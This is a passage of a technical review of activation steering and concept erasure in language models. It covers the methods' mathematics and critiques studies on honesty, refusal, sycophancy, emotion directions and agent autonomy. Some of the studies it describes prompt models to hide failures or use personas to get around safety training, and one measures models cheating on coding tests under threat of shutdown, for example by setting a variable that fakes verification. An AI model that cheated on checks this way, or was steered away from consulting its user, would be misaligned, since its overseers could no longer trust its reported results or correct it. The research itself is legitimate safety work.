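An experimenter can move only the activations on the wrong side of a threshold, to avoid disturbing those without the behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compared two such rules with shifting every activation by the same amount. System prompts told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B to hide a past failure or to be dismissive towards distressed users. The researchers then steered the models towards honesty or compassion, and another model scored the responses from 0 to 100.

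Let $\rho$ be a token's component along the direction and $m$ the probe's decision boundary. The three methods are:

- **Fixed coefficient:** add $\alpha$ times the gap between the two groups' averages to every token.
- **Target projection:** if $\rho < m$, set the component to $\mu_+ + \alpha \sigma_+$, where $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+$ are the average and standard deviation for honest or compassionate responses.
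- **Mirror projection:** if $\rho < m$, add $2\alpha(m - \rho)$ to the component, so that $\alpha = 1$ reflects it to the other side of the boundary.

All three methods use a probe's weight vector as the direction. In three of the four combinations of model and trait, this vector was close to the mean difference, with average cosines of 0.94 to 0.99, so steering along one was almost the same as steering along the other. For honesty in Qwen, the average cosine was lower, at 0.80.

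The best target for honesty, $\alpha = 36$, was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest responses. Herbster and colleagues computed those standard deviations from averages over whole responses, which vary less than values for single tokens, but the target was still far above the average. The best mirror setting for honesty, $\alpha = 4$, put a token seven times as far past the boundary as it had been short of it. The experiment therefore compares selective strong pushes with uniform strong pushes, and provides little evidence about resetting to a typical value.

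| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty score | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Fixed coefficient | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target projection | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

*Trait scores are under the malicious system prompts. With well-behaved prompts and no steering, they were 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, scored here as percentage correct.*

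All three methods suppressed much of the dishonesty and dismissiveness. The selective rules usually reduced general ability less than the fixed push did, but under honesty steering, target projection lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by 16 points, a larger drop than the fixed push caused. Herbster and colleagues had set the honesty boundary using honest and dishonest responses, and many tokens in neutral exam questions had components below it, so the rule treated them as dishonest and moved them to the distant target. In Qwen, target projection lowered accuracy by only about 0.6 points, but it also restored less honesty than the fixed push, with a score of 66 against 80.

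*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports an intervention that does use an ordinary value. The direction it uses separates a model's default assistant character from other characters the model can play. If an activation's component along that direction falls below a floor $\tau$, the intervention raises it to $\tau$; otherwise it changes nothing. The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the values recorded across 912,000 responses, close to the average for the default assistant. They applied the floor at 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B because they found that a useful effect required intervening at several layers at once. Harmful responses to prompts that use a persona to get around safety training fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers had chosen the settings using those same measurements, so the results on new prompts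 could be somewhat worse.

### What concept erasure guarantees

Concept erasure instead aims to edit activations so that no linear classifier can recover a label from them. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that this happens exactly when every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average activation. If all the classes share one average, the classifier can therefore do no better than giving the same answer every time.

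Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the affine edit that does so with the smallest mean squared change. For two classes, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - d\;\frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot d}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the activations, and $w$ contains the best probe's weights. LEACE therefore uses the probe's weights to measure how much to remove, and the mean difference as the direction to remove it along.

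In the earlier two-coordinate example, the mean difference was (2, 0) and the best probe's weights were (1, −3). LEACE turns an activation $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(3x_2, x_2)$, which keeps the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ predicts. Projecting out the mean difference gives $(0, x_2)$. Both edits remove all the information a linear probe could use, but LEACE changes the activations less, with a mean squared change of 1.19 compared with 2 for projecting out.

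*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proved that projecting out the mean difference is the same as the LEACE edit when the activations have an average of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Activations centred far from the origin don't meet the first condition. Researchers also have to estimate the averages and covariances from a sample, so the guarantee holds exactly only for that sample.

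### Why a behaviour can survive erasure

Making a label unreadable can make the behaviour more common. In the example with averages of −1 and −5, suppose the two groups are the same size and the probe's weights point along the mean difference. LEACE then sets every component to −3, halfway between the two averages. No classifier can now tell the groups apart along this direction, but if the later layers produce the behaviour whenever the component exceeds −4, the model will produce it on every prompt.

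In preliminary tests, Marshall and colleagues found that erasure methods such as LEACE did not improve their control of refusal and often made it worse, though they did not establish why.

The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that, after erasure, some component is +2 or −2 equally often when the behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent. The averages are equal, so a linear classifier does no better than chance. But two neurons, one responding to positive values and the other to negative values, can together separate the groups perfectly, and a language model's layers contain many such neurons. Belrose and colleagues suspect that it is infeasible to block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

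After a label is erased across a whole dataset, even a linear classifier may recover it within a subgroup. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the vectors that image models compute from chest X-rays, to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. Tubes are common in patients with a collapsed lung, so the two labels are correlated. After erasure, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The paper proves that when two labels are associated, an affine edit cannot make the average vectors equal across values of one label, both overall and within each group defined by the other, unless it also removes all linear information about the other label. The proof also applies to a language model's activations. If refusals are more common on some topics, erasing the refusal label overall can leave it detectable among prompts on one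 topic.

A model may also use a property at a different layer from the one where a probe detects it best. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT, an older language model, at a single layer each time. The erasure affected BERT's predictions only mildly until layer 8 and harmed them most at layer 11, although probes detected parts of speech best at earlier layers.

They then erased the same information at every layer of several larger models. They fitted each layer's edit after applying the previous ones, since each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model relies on linear information about parts of speech. But Pythia 12B's error rose to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 it would get by predicting from word frequencies alone.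 Losing useful information can't by itself make a model worse than that, so the edit must also have left later layers with activations they processed poorly. Belrose and colleagues call for tests that erase narrower concepts and measure behaviour.

### A removal test on refusal and sycophancy

*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, an unreviewed 2026 post by one author on the forum LessWrong, does measure behaviour. It tests refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in what it describes as four model families. The author extracted each direction both as a mean difference and as the weights of a logistic regression probe. According to the post, every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and subtracting more of any direction steadily reduced the behaviour. Projecting the directions out gave much less consistent results.

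| Model and behaviour | Mean difference projected out | Probe direction projected out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Behaviour fell | Behaviour fell |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Behaviour rose by 3 percentage points | Behaviour fell |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Behaviour fell | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Did not suppress it | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

The post's table lists only these three families. It also gives an AUROC of 0.49 for the mean difference in Mistral, which contradicts the claim that every direction reached at least 0.91. The sycophancy result fits the earlier finding that projecting out a probe's weights can leave most of the mean difference in place. The Gemma result is the opposite, which the post attributes to a confound in the mean difference, such as formality or sentence length.

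A small example shows how this could happen. Let $x_1$ drive the behaviour, let $x_2$ be a confound, and let the mean difference be (1, 3). Projecting it out changes the causal coordinate to

$$x_1' = 0.9\,x_1 - 0.3\,x_2$$

On an average positive example, (1, 3), this gives zero, so the removal appears to work on the kind of text used to find the direction. If a prompt has the behaviour but not the confound ($x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$), $x_1$ falls only to 0.9. If $x_2$ is −3, removing the direction raises $x_1$ from 1 to 1.8, which strengthens the behaviour.

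The post proposes finding the direction along which activations vary most within each class, projecting it out, and computing the mean difference again. It calls this whitening, although full whitening would rescale every direction to have equal variance. In the example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated within each class and have standard deviations of 1 and 10. Whitening then removes $x_2$ and leaves (1, 0), and projecting that out sets $x_1$ to zero on every prompt. The best probe would also do well here, because its weights are (1, 0.03). This could explain why the probe direction worked in Gemma when the mean difference did not. With the whitened direction, Gemma's refusal rate fell by 17 points instead of rising by 3.

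The post proposes treating a low cosine between the original and whitened mean differences as a warning sign. The cosine was 0.12 in Mistral and 0.54 in Gemma, but at least 0.92 for refusal in Llama-3 and 1.00 for sycophancy. The procedure keeps the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and uses the whitened one otherwise. It then projects out the chosen direction and accepts it only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour lies entirely on the expected side of zero. This produced working directions in 17 of the 22 cases tested and gave a warning in the other 5.

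The author chose the 0.80 threshold from the same data, in the gap between the low and high cosines, so the 17 successes don't show that it would work well on a new model or behaviour. The cosine also doesn't distinguish a confound from a cause. If $x_1$ varied most within each class instead, whitening would remove the causal coordinate and leave (0, 3). The cosine with the original (1, 3) would be 0.95, and the procedure would keep a direction that is mostly the confound. The final removal test could still reveal the mistake if some of its prompts produced the behaviour without the confound.

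## How one probe direction comes to contain several features

The removal tests on Gemma-2 suggested that its mean difference for refusal contained something besides refusal. Most directions are probably mixtures, because labelled texts rarely differ in only one way. Models also seem to represent more properties than an activation has dimensions, so even a direction for a single property overlaps with many others. Subtracting a mixed direction changes everything in it, and the cause of the behaviour may be only a small part of that mixture.

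### Superposition and interference

A feature is a property that a model represents along a direction of its own, such as whether a text is in French. On the usual account, an activation is a constant plus the sum of the features present:

$$h = b + \sum_i a_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the unit-length direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. Gemma 2-2B-it's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so at most 2,304 of these directions can be perpendicular to one another. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed in small networks how a model can represent more features than that, which they called superposition. The features get nearly perpendicular directions, which does little harm as long as only a few are active at once.

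Scoring an activation along $f_1$ gives

$$f_1 \cdot h = f_1 \cdot b + a_1 + \sum_{i \neq 1} a_i\,(f_1 \cdot f_i)$$

The last sum is interference from the other features. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.2. A feature present at strength 1 still stands out clearly, so a probe can detect it.

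Overlap between features causes more trouble for steering, because subtracting $\alpha f_1$ changes the reading of every other feature by $-\alpha\,(f_1 \cdot f_i)$. At $\alpha = 1$ these changes are about 0.02 each, and later layers that filter out weak readings won't be affected. At $\alpha = 50$ they are about 1 each, as large as the reading from a feature that is present. These numbers assume randomly placed features. Related features probably lie closer together, so steering would disturb them at a smaller $\alpha$.

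### How labels mix a cause with other things

A mean difference would contain several features even without superposition. Under the same account, it is

$$d = \sum_i \left(\bar{a}_{i,\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{i,\text{without}}\right) f_i$$

A feature drops out only if its average is the same in both sets of texts.

Suppose a model sometimes cheats on a coding test, and three perpendicular features differ between responses that cheat and responses that don't. The first is the inclination that makes the model cheat. The second is a consequence, the cheating code the model has already written. The third is a confound, the test scenario in the prompt, because some scenarios lead to more cheating than others. If the average differences are 1, 2 and 2, then $d = (1, 2, 2)$, which has length 3.

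| Activation | Before | After subtracting $d$ | After projecting $d$ out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating under way, usual scenario | (1, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Cheating under way, another scenario | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, −2) | (0.44, 0.89, −1.11) |
| About to cheat, another scenario | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −2, −2) | (0.89, −0.22, −0.22) |
| Not cheating, usual scenario | (0, 0, 2) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−0.44, −0.89, 1.11) |

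*Each triple gives the cause, the consequence and the confound.*

Subtracting all of $d$ always removes the cause, but the subtracted vector is three times as long as the change in the cause, and subtracting it leaves the other features at values that may never occur in ordinary text. Projecting out $d$ can leave most of the cause in place. In the earlier example with a confound, 89% of the cause remains if the model is about to cheat but hasn't yet written any of the code.

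A probe can be much worse, because it gives the most weight to whichever feature has the cleanest signal. Suppose the features vary independently within each group, with standard deviations of 1 for the cause, 0.2 for the consequence and 0.5 for the confound. The best probe's weights are then proportional to (1, 50, 8), and a push of length 3 against that direction lowers the cause by only 0.06. The probe would still be extremely accurate, because code that is already on the page is excellent evidence of cheating.

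### Emotion directions and the words that come with them

Researchers often compute emotion directions from stories that express an emotion, and those stories tend to contain words for that emotion. Keeman (2026) objects in *Whether, Not Which* that every study claiming to find emotion circuits in language models used text with explicit emotion words. The circuits might therefore detect words such as "devastated" rather than the emotion itself.

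In the best-known work of this kind, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and studied what they mean for its behaviour. *Gemotions*, an independent replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, describes two steps for cleaning up such directions. After averaging the activations over each story, it subtracts the average over all 171 emotions to remove what the stories have in common. It then projects out the main directions along which neutral dialogue varies, to remove syntax, topic and style. Neither step would reliably remove emotion words, since these differ between emotions and are probably rare in neutral dialogue.

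Directions with different labels can also be nearly the same. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a small unreviewed study from 2026, followed up the work on Claude with experiments on Gemma 2-2B-it. The author built one direction from calm to desperate and another from confident to anxious. With 100 hand-picked pairs of stories for each, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.11. With 500 pairs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.88, and both directions ran roughly from pleasant to unpleasant. The author attributes this to the larger sample, but the stories also had a different writer, and Claude may have made its calm characters confident.

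When a direction contains an extra feature, that feature may not be what produces the steering effect. For example, steering models towards positive emotions makes them more sycophantic. *The Geometry of Yes* tested whether this happens because the emotion directions also contain compliance, and reports that the compliance directions were not responsible in Qwen 2.5-32B-Instruct or Gemma 3 27B IT.

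### A cheating probe that recognised the prompt

The prompts in *Emotion steering moves cheat* tell the model that it is on its last attempt at a coding test and faces shutdown if it fails. Each scenario offers a way to fake success, such as setting an environment variable that marks the solution as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response cheated. The 17 conditions varied in scenario and emotion steering. The author trained probes to predict cheating from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

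In five-fold cross-validation, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. When the author held out a whole condition at a time, the AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52. The probes had mostly learned which condition a response came from. The post calls the higher figure "within-cell", but the probes could have learned little within a condition, because a model given the same prompt and the same steering computes the same activation at the last prompt token every time, whatever it goes on to write. Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 56% across conditions, so scoring each response only by its condition's rate would give an AUROC of about 0.75 if every condition had the same number of responses.

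To suppress cheating, the author trained new directions on activations recorded during the responses, including one for cheating itself, instead of steering with these probes. The held-out test did not cover the new directions. The intervention subtracted a direction from every token of the prompt and response at layer 20. The author doesn't report the strength, or whether the code subtracted a fixed amount or projected the direction out. These details matter because too weak a push would also leave cheating unchanged.

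| Condition | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable, no emotion steering | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
| Environment variable, steered towards calm and confident | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Cached answers, steered towards calm and confident | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |
| Average change, in percentage points | 0 | −9 |

*Cheating rates before and after subtracting the cheating direction.*

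Each condition had only 30 to 50 responses, so each change is uncertain by 20 to 25 points either way. Before any suppression, the two judges disagreed by 47 points about how often the model cheated in the first condition. The results make a large, consistent reduction unlikely, but a modest one could easily have gone unnoticed.

Steering could fail because the probe direction mostly represents a consequence of the behaviour. In cheating responses, the component along the cheating direction started low, peaked about 55% of the way through, and then declined. In honest responses, it stayed roughly flat. An SAE feature associated with cheating also spiked around the point where the model wrote the cheating code. If the direction mainly represents the presence of this code, subtracting it would have little effect on the model's earlier decision to write the code.

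### Whether subtracting is different from adding

The study's results count against the author's other explanation, that adding a direction changes cheating and subtracting one doesn't. The author also built an authorization direction from 100 pairs of stories about AI agents acting with or without permission. Steering at strength −0.10, which subtracts the direction at a tenth of the activation's length, reduced cheating by 5 to 45 percentage points in the seven cases where steering had a clear effect. In one scenario the rate fell from 65% to 20%. Steering away from calm and confident also cut cheating in the environment-variable scenario, from 26% to 4%.

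The source of each direction could explain the different results. The authorization stories contrast reasons for acting, whereas the cheating direction comes from responses that already contain the act. But the author also applied the authorization direction at layer 17 and the cheating direction at layer 20, and only one judge scored the authorization results. Subtracting both directions at the same layer, with pushes of the same length, would show whether the source is responsible.

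Steering along the authorization direction also affected other features, even though that direction was exactly perpendicular to the calm direction. When the steering strength went from −0.10 to +0.10, the activations of the resulting responses moved by 7.2 along the authorization direction, 3.4 along calm and 2.8 along confident. The later layers, and the text the model went on to write, introduced emotions that were absent from the steering vector.

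Similarity between directions also didn't predict their effects. Two further sets of stories were used to compute new versions of the authorization direction. One had a cosine of 0.67 with the original but changed cheating by only 3 points between the negative and positive strengths, while the other had a lower cosine, 0.60, and changed it by 32 points. A cosine doesn't show which features two directions share, so a high cosine can come mostly from features that don't affect cheating.

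### Error directions in medical questions

Wrong answers differ from right ones in many ways, which makes a direction for one kind of error hard to isolate. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reason through 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each, and sorted the 34,532 wrong responses into categories:

- Overthinking (31.0%): a wrong response of more than 200 tokens to a question that the model answered correctly in at least 60% of its attempts.
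- Knowledge deficit (21.5%): a response that states false medical facts.
- Reasoning chain break (34.5%): a response whose facts are mostly right but whose logic fails.

The remaining 13.0% were unclear. The "overthinking" category is broader than its name suggests. Over 99% of all wrong responses were longer than 200 tokens, so in practice the category means an occasional mistake on a question the model usually gets right.

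Probes detected overthinking less well than they detect the behaviours in most steering studies. The AUROC for separating overthinking from other errors was 0.672. A probe that separated overthinking from correct responses was right 81.5% of the time.

For each category, Liu computed the mean difference between correct and wrong responses. The three resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.82. Liu then scaled them to length one and averaged them into a shared direction, which accounted for 88% of the overthinking direction's squared length in Llama and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B.

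The measurement establishes that the three labels produced nearly the same direction. It doesn't establish that this reflects overlap with "task-critical computation", which is how Liu describes it. The shared direction is just the average difference between right and wrong responses, and its construction doesn't identify what the model computes with it. The 88% figure also adds little information beyond the cosines. If three directions of length one all have cosines of 0.82 with one another, then (1 + 2 × 0.82)/3, or 88%, of each one's squared length must lie along their average.

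Liu tested 29 steering settings on Llama with 1,273 new questions, and none improved accuracy reliably. Steering each response with the direction for its detected category lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. It corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers but spoiled 17.4% of the right ones, and these effects nearly cancelled out because the model originally had about twice as many right answers as wrong ones. Steering along the shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, even though that direction points from wrong responses towards right ones. Steering with an overthinking probe's weights raised accuracy by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points at one strength and lowered it by 3.8 points at twice that strength.

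Liu also found that projecting out the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Liu calls this method LEACE in the abstract, but explains in a footnote that it was a plain projection of the mean difference. On a subset of 300 questions, projecting out ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. Liu suggests that the overthinking direction overlaps with the representations the model uses for reasoning, or that correct reasoning itself requires it. Another possibility is that projection did harm by setting the component to zero, which may have been the wrong value for it. The random directions don't rule this out, because an activation usually has only a small component along a random direction, and removing it changes little.

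Liu also reports almost no correlation (−0.002) between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question. The paper doesn't say how many questions this covers or how Liu measured the effect on each one, so the correlation is weak evidence.

For comparison, Liu steered the same model towards refusal, which raised the number of refusals on 50 borderline prompts from 4 to at most 9. The refusal direction had 99.9% of its squared length outside the shared error direction, and Liu proposes that this kind of specificity could predict whether steering will work. But a random vector with 4,096 coordinates would get about the same score. The comparison shows that refusal has little to do with medical errors, but the refusal direction could still contain several features.

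Liu trained a small neural network on the same kind of labels to move the activations of overthinking responses towards the average for correct responses, by an amount that depends on the activation. The network did better than any fixed vector, raising accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. The labels evidently contained some usable information that a fixed vector couldn't exploit.

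### Five traits and one change in behaviour

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) found a similar lack of specificity in a larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Yap wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring out or suppress five traits, trained a probe for each trait, and turned the probes into steering vectors. The steered model worked on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, use files or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of the model's actions were questions to the user, and it took no action in 38% of the tasks.

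| Trait | Probe fit ($R^2$) | Change in questions to the user | Change in other actions | Tasks with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.865 | −0.87 | +1.04 | 36% |
| Tool-use eagerness | 0.792 | −0.60 | +0.39 | 26% |
| Deference | 0.737 | −0.58 | +0.80 | 46% |
| Persistence | 0.561 | −0.45 | +0.28 | 40% |
| Risk calibration | 0.795 | −0.51 | 0.00 | 70% |

*Results at the best setting for each trait. Changes are in standard deviations. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the labels that the probe explains.*

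All five vectors made the model ask fewer questions, including the one for deference. Yap concludes that they mainly move the model along a single agency axis, which runs from deferring to the user to acting independently.

This result comes partly from how the behaviours were measured. Yap scores autonomy as 1 if the model never asks the user and deference as 1 if it ever does, so the two scores are exact opposites. The unsteered model also asks so often that almost any disturbance could reduce its questions. Steering with the risk vector reduced questions without increasing other actions, and the model did nothing in 70% of tasks, which looks more like disruption than independence. The evidence for a shared shift towards acting is better for the autonomy, tool use and deference vectors.

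Yap derived the tool-use and risk vectors from the same layer, and the probes fitted almost equally well, but the vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.017. Steering with either vector reduced questions by similar amounts, while only the tool-use vector increased other actions. Two vectors can therefore have a similar effect on a behaviour without sharing a direction, since the rest of the network can respond in similar ways to quite different vectors.

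Yap's labels also describe the prompts rather than the model's behaviour, so a probe trained on them can learn whether a prompt calls for autonomy. This could explain why the autonomy vector worked only when Yap added it while the model was processing the prompt. Adding it only during generation changed the number of other actions by 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 1.01 when it was present throughout. Yap's own explanation is that this model's behaviour is determined while it processes the prompt.

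### Useful and redundant doubt

Reasoning models often interrupt their reasoning with a word such as "Wait" to check their work. Many of these checks change nothing, so suppressing them should save time, provided that steering against the direction doesn't also suppress the useful ones.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a direction that makes Qwen3-1.7B carry on instead of checking its work. One model describes an activation in words, and another turns a description back into an activation. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt, and replaced the part of each description that predicted what came next with a fixed sentence about continuing the derivation. The direction is the average difference between the activations produced from the original and edited descriptions.

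Adding the direction at paragraph breaks reduced token use by 31.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and lowered accuracy by 3.05 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, but it fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. Adding random directions of the same length did not reduce token use.

To find out which doubts were useful, Vitenko had the model answer before and after each one. The answer changed from wrong to right in 1.8% of cases and stayed right in 41%. In most of the others it stayed wrong. A direction built only from the redundant doubts, where the answer stayed right, had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 with directions built from the useful doubts or from all of them. On 400 hard questions, steering against it reduced token use by 30.2% and accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 29.5% and 3.3 points for the original direction.

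A probe could nevertheless distinguish useful doubts from redundant ones with an AUROC of 0.75. When two directions have a cosine of 0.98, each still has a component perpendicular to the other that is about a fifth of its length, and a probe can use such a small difference. Steering along either direction mostly moves the activation along the component they share.

The method probably accounts for some of the high cosine, because every edit inserts the same sentence and its effect is therefore present in every difference. Five rewordings of that sentence gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.75, whereas changing the solutions or the points within them gave cosines between 0.93 and 0.999. The 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that the model represents both kinds of doubt in the same way. Vitenko also computed an ordinary mean difference between activations before "Wait" and before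 other paragraphs, without an inserted sentence. Steering with this direction also reduced both token use, by 20.1%, and accuracy, by 1.45 points, on MATH-500, though Vitenko did not split the direction by usefulness.

Vitenko then tried skipping the steering wherever another probe, with an AUROC of 0.84, predicted that a useful check was about to start. This saved fewer tokens than skipping the same share of places at random (20.1% against 29.5%) and preserved no more accuracy. Useful checks are so rare that even a fairly good probe will mostly flag places without one.

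Subtracting Vitenko's direction worked as well as adding it. At a quarter of the usual strength, subtraction nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs, from 28.7 to 53.2 per response. A separate direction, built by editing the same descriptions to predict more doubt, did not increase doubt. Its cosine with the original direction was 0.02, so the two directions were nearly orthogonal, even though the edits that produced them had opposite meanings.

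### What sparse autoencoders show about a direction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks like the right tool for separating these mixtures. It learns a dictionary of feature directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The largest SAEs that Yap trained have 16,384 features for activations with 2,048 coordinates. They compute

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(\text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\right)\right), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b$$

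where $z$ lists the strength of each feature and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructed activation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the largest $k$ values, 64 to 128 of them in Yap's SAEs.

Mayne and colleagues argued in 2024 that putting a steering vector through the SAE in place of $h$ gives misleading answers about what the vector contains. One reason is that steering vectors are unlike the activations the SAE was trained on. Those activations lie around a large average, which the SAE accounts for by subtracting $b$. Taking a difference between activations already cancels the average, so subtracting $b$ from a short steering vector leaves something close to $-b$. The resulting features then reflect $b$ more than the steering vector.

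Their other objection is that the strengths in $z$ can't be negative, although a behaviour can involve less of a feature as well as more. Suppose a mean difference is +1 along one feature and −2 along a perpendicular one. Even a perfect SAE would capture only the first, and lose 80% of the vector's squared length. Encoding the reversed vector would recover the second feature but lose the first.

Both problems go away if the researcher encodes the activations first and takes the difference afterwards:

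$$d = W_{\text{dec}}^\top\left(\bar{z}_{\text{with}} - \bar{z}_{\text{without}}\right) + \left(\bar{e}_{\text{with}} - \bar{e}_{\text{without}}\right)$$

Here $e = h - \hat{h}$ is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAE is now applied only to ordinary activations, and the difference between the average strengths can be negative. The last term is the part of the mean difference that the features don't explain. If it is large, the list of features could be missing the part that drives the behaviour.

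Yap uses this comparison of features between the two kinds of prompt to choose a layer for each trait. To build the steering vectors, Yap trains the probe on the feature strengths in $z$ and decodes its weights, so that $v = W_{\text{dec}}^\top w$. Mayne and colleagues' objections don't apply, since no steering vector goes through the encoder. But decoding the weights treats them as amounts of each feature, which again confuses weights with displacements, this time in different coordinates. Yap did not compare these vectors with ordinary mean differences.

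Even an accurate list of features wouldn't show which of them cause the behaviour. *Emotion steering moves cheat* used a classifier to find an SAE feature that correlated with cheating. Holding that feature at zero while the model responded raised cheating by about 25 percentage points in the environment-variable scenario, and holding it at a high value raised cheating by about the same amount. If the feature controlled cheating, the two changes should have had opposite effects. The author concludes that both interventions instead disrupted the model's deliberation.

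## How the effect of a push depends on context and on the layers that follow

A push along a direction changes the text only through the later layers, and their response depends on the prompt. The same push can suppress a behaviour on one prompt, have no effect on another, and strengthen it on a third. For small pushes, a short derivation shows what determines the effect.

### From the activation to the next token

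The layers above the push turn the activation into a number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A token's probability depends on how its logit compares with the others, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing.

The Jacobian is a table of how much each logit changes when each coordinate of the activation increases slightly. Writing it as $J_h$, a small push $\alpha v$ changes the logits by

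$$\Delta z \approx \alpha J_h v, \qquad J_h = \frac{\partial z}{\partial h}$$

The Jacobian of the token logits with respect to the activation is a table that combines everything the later layers do to a small push. For Gemma 2-2B-it, it has about 256,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 2,304 columns, one for each dimension of the activation. Because the later layers aren't linear, each activation has its own table, so the effect of a push depends on the prompt.

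Suppose a concept shows up in certain tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let $r$ be a vector with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other, so that $q = r \cdot p$ is the probability that the next token is one of them. Differentiating the softmax gives the change in each token's probability:

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i \left(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\, \Delta z_j\right)$$

The sum is the average change in the logits, weighted by probability. A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than that average. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives a covariance, also weighted by probability:

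$$\Delta q \approx \text{Cov}_p(r,\ \alpha J_h v)$$

A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use this to split the effect of a push into three factors:

$$\Delta q \approx \alpha\ \underbrace{\sigma_p(J_h v)}_{\text{capacity}}\ \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\ \underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(r,\ J_h v)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

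Capacity measures how much the push changes the logits relative to one another, regardless of which tokens it favours. Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the probability of the concept's tokens, so it is largest when $q$ is 0.5 and close to zero when $q$ is near 0 or 1. Alignment is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens in this context and negative if it favours competing tokens.

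For example, suppose the next token could be "cannot" (probability 0.2), "Sure" (0.5) or "The" (0.3). A push meant to promote refusal raises the logit of "cannot" by 0.1 and that of "Sure" by 0.2. The probability-weighted average rise is 0.12, which is more than the rise for "cannot", so "cannot" becomes less likely. The capacity of the push is 0.087, the responsiveness is 0.4 and the alignment is −0.115. Their product is the change in the probability of "cannot", about −0.004. Subtracting the same push makes "cannot" slightly more likely, even though it lowers that token's logit. If the push were ten times as large, adding or subtracting it would make "cannot" less likely, so the formula is reliable only for small pushes.

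### A few dozen influential directions

Shafran and Geva measured these factors in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at five depths in each. They used 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations. They had an OpenAI model complete 304 sentence openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once neutrally and once for each concept, and counted a token as expressing a concept if it occurred in that concept's completions and never in the neutral ones. This definition is loose because a few hundred neutral sentences leave out many ordinary words.

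To test whether capacity predicts how much the output changes, activations were pushed along 64 random directions at 14 strengths. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along direction $v$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities should be about $\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\sigma_p(J_h v)^2$. The measured divergences closely matched this prediction.

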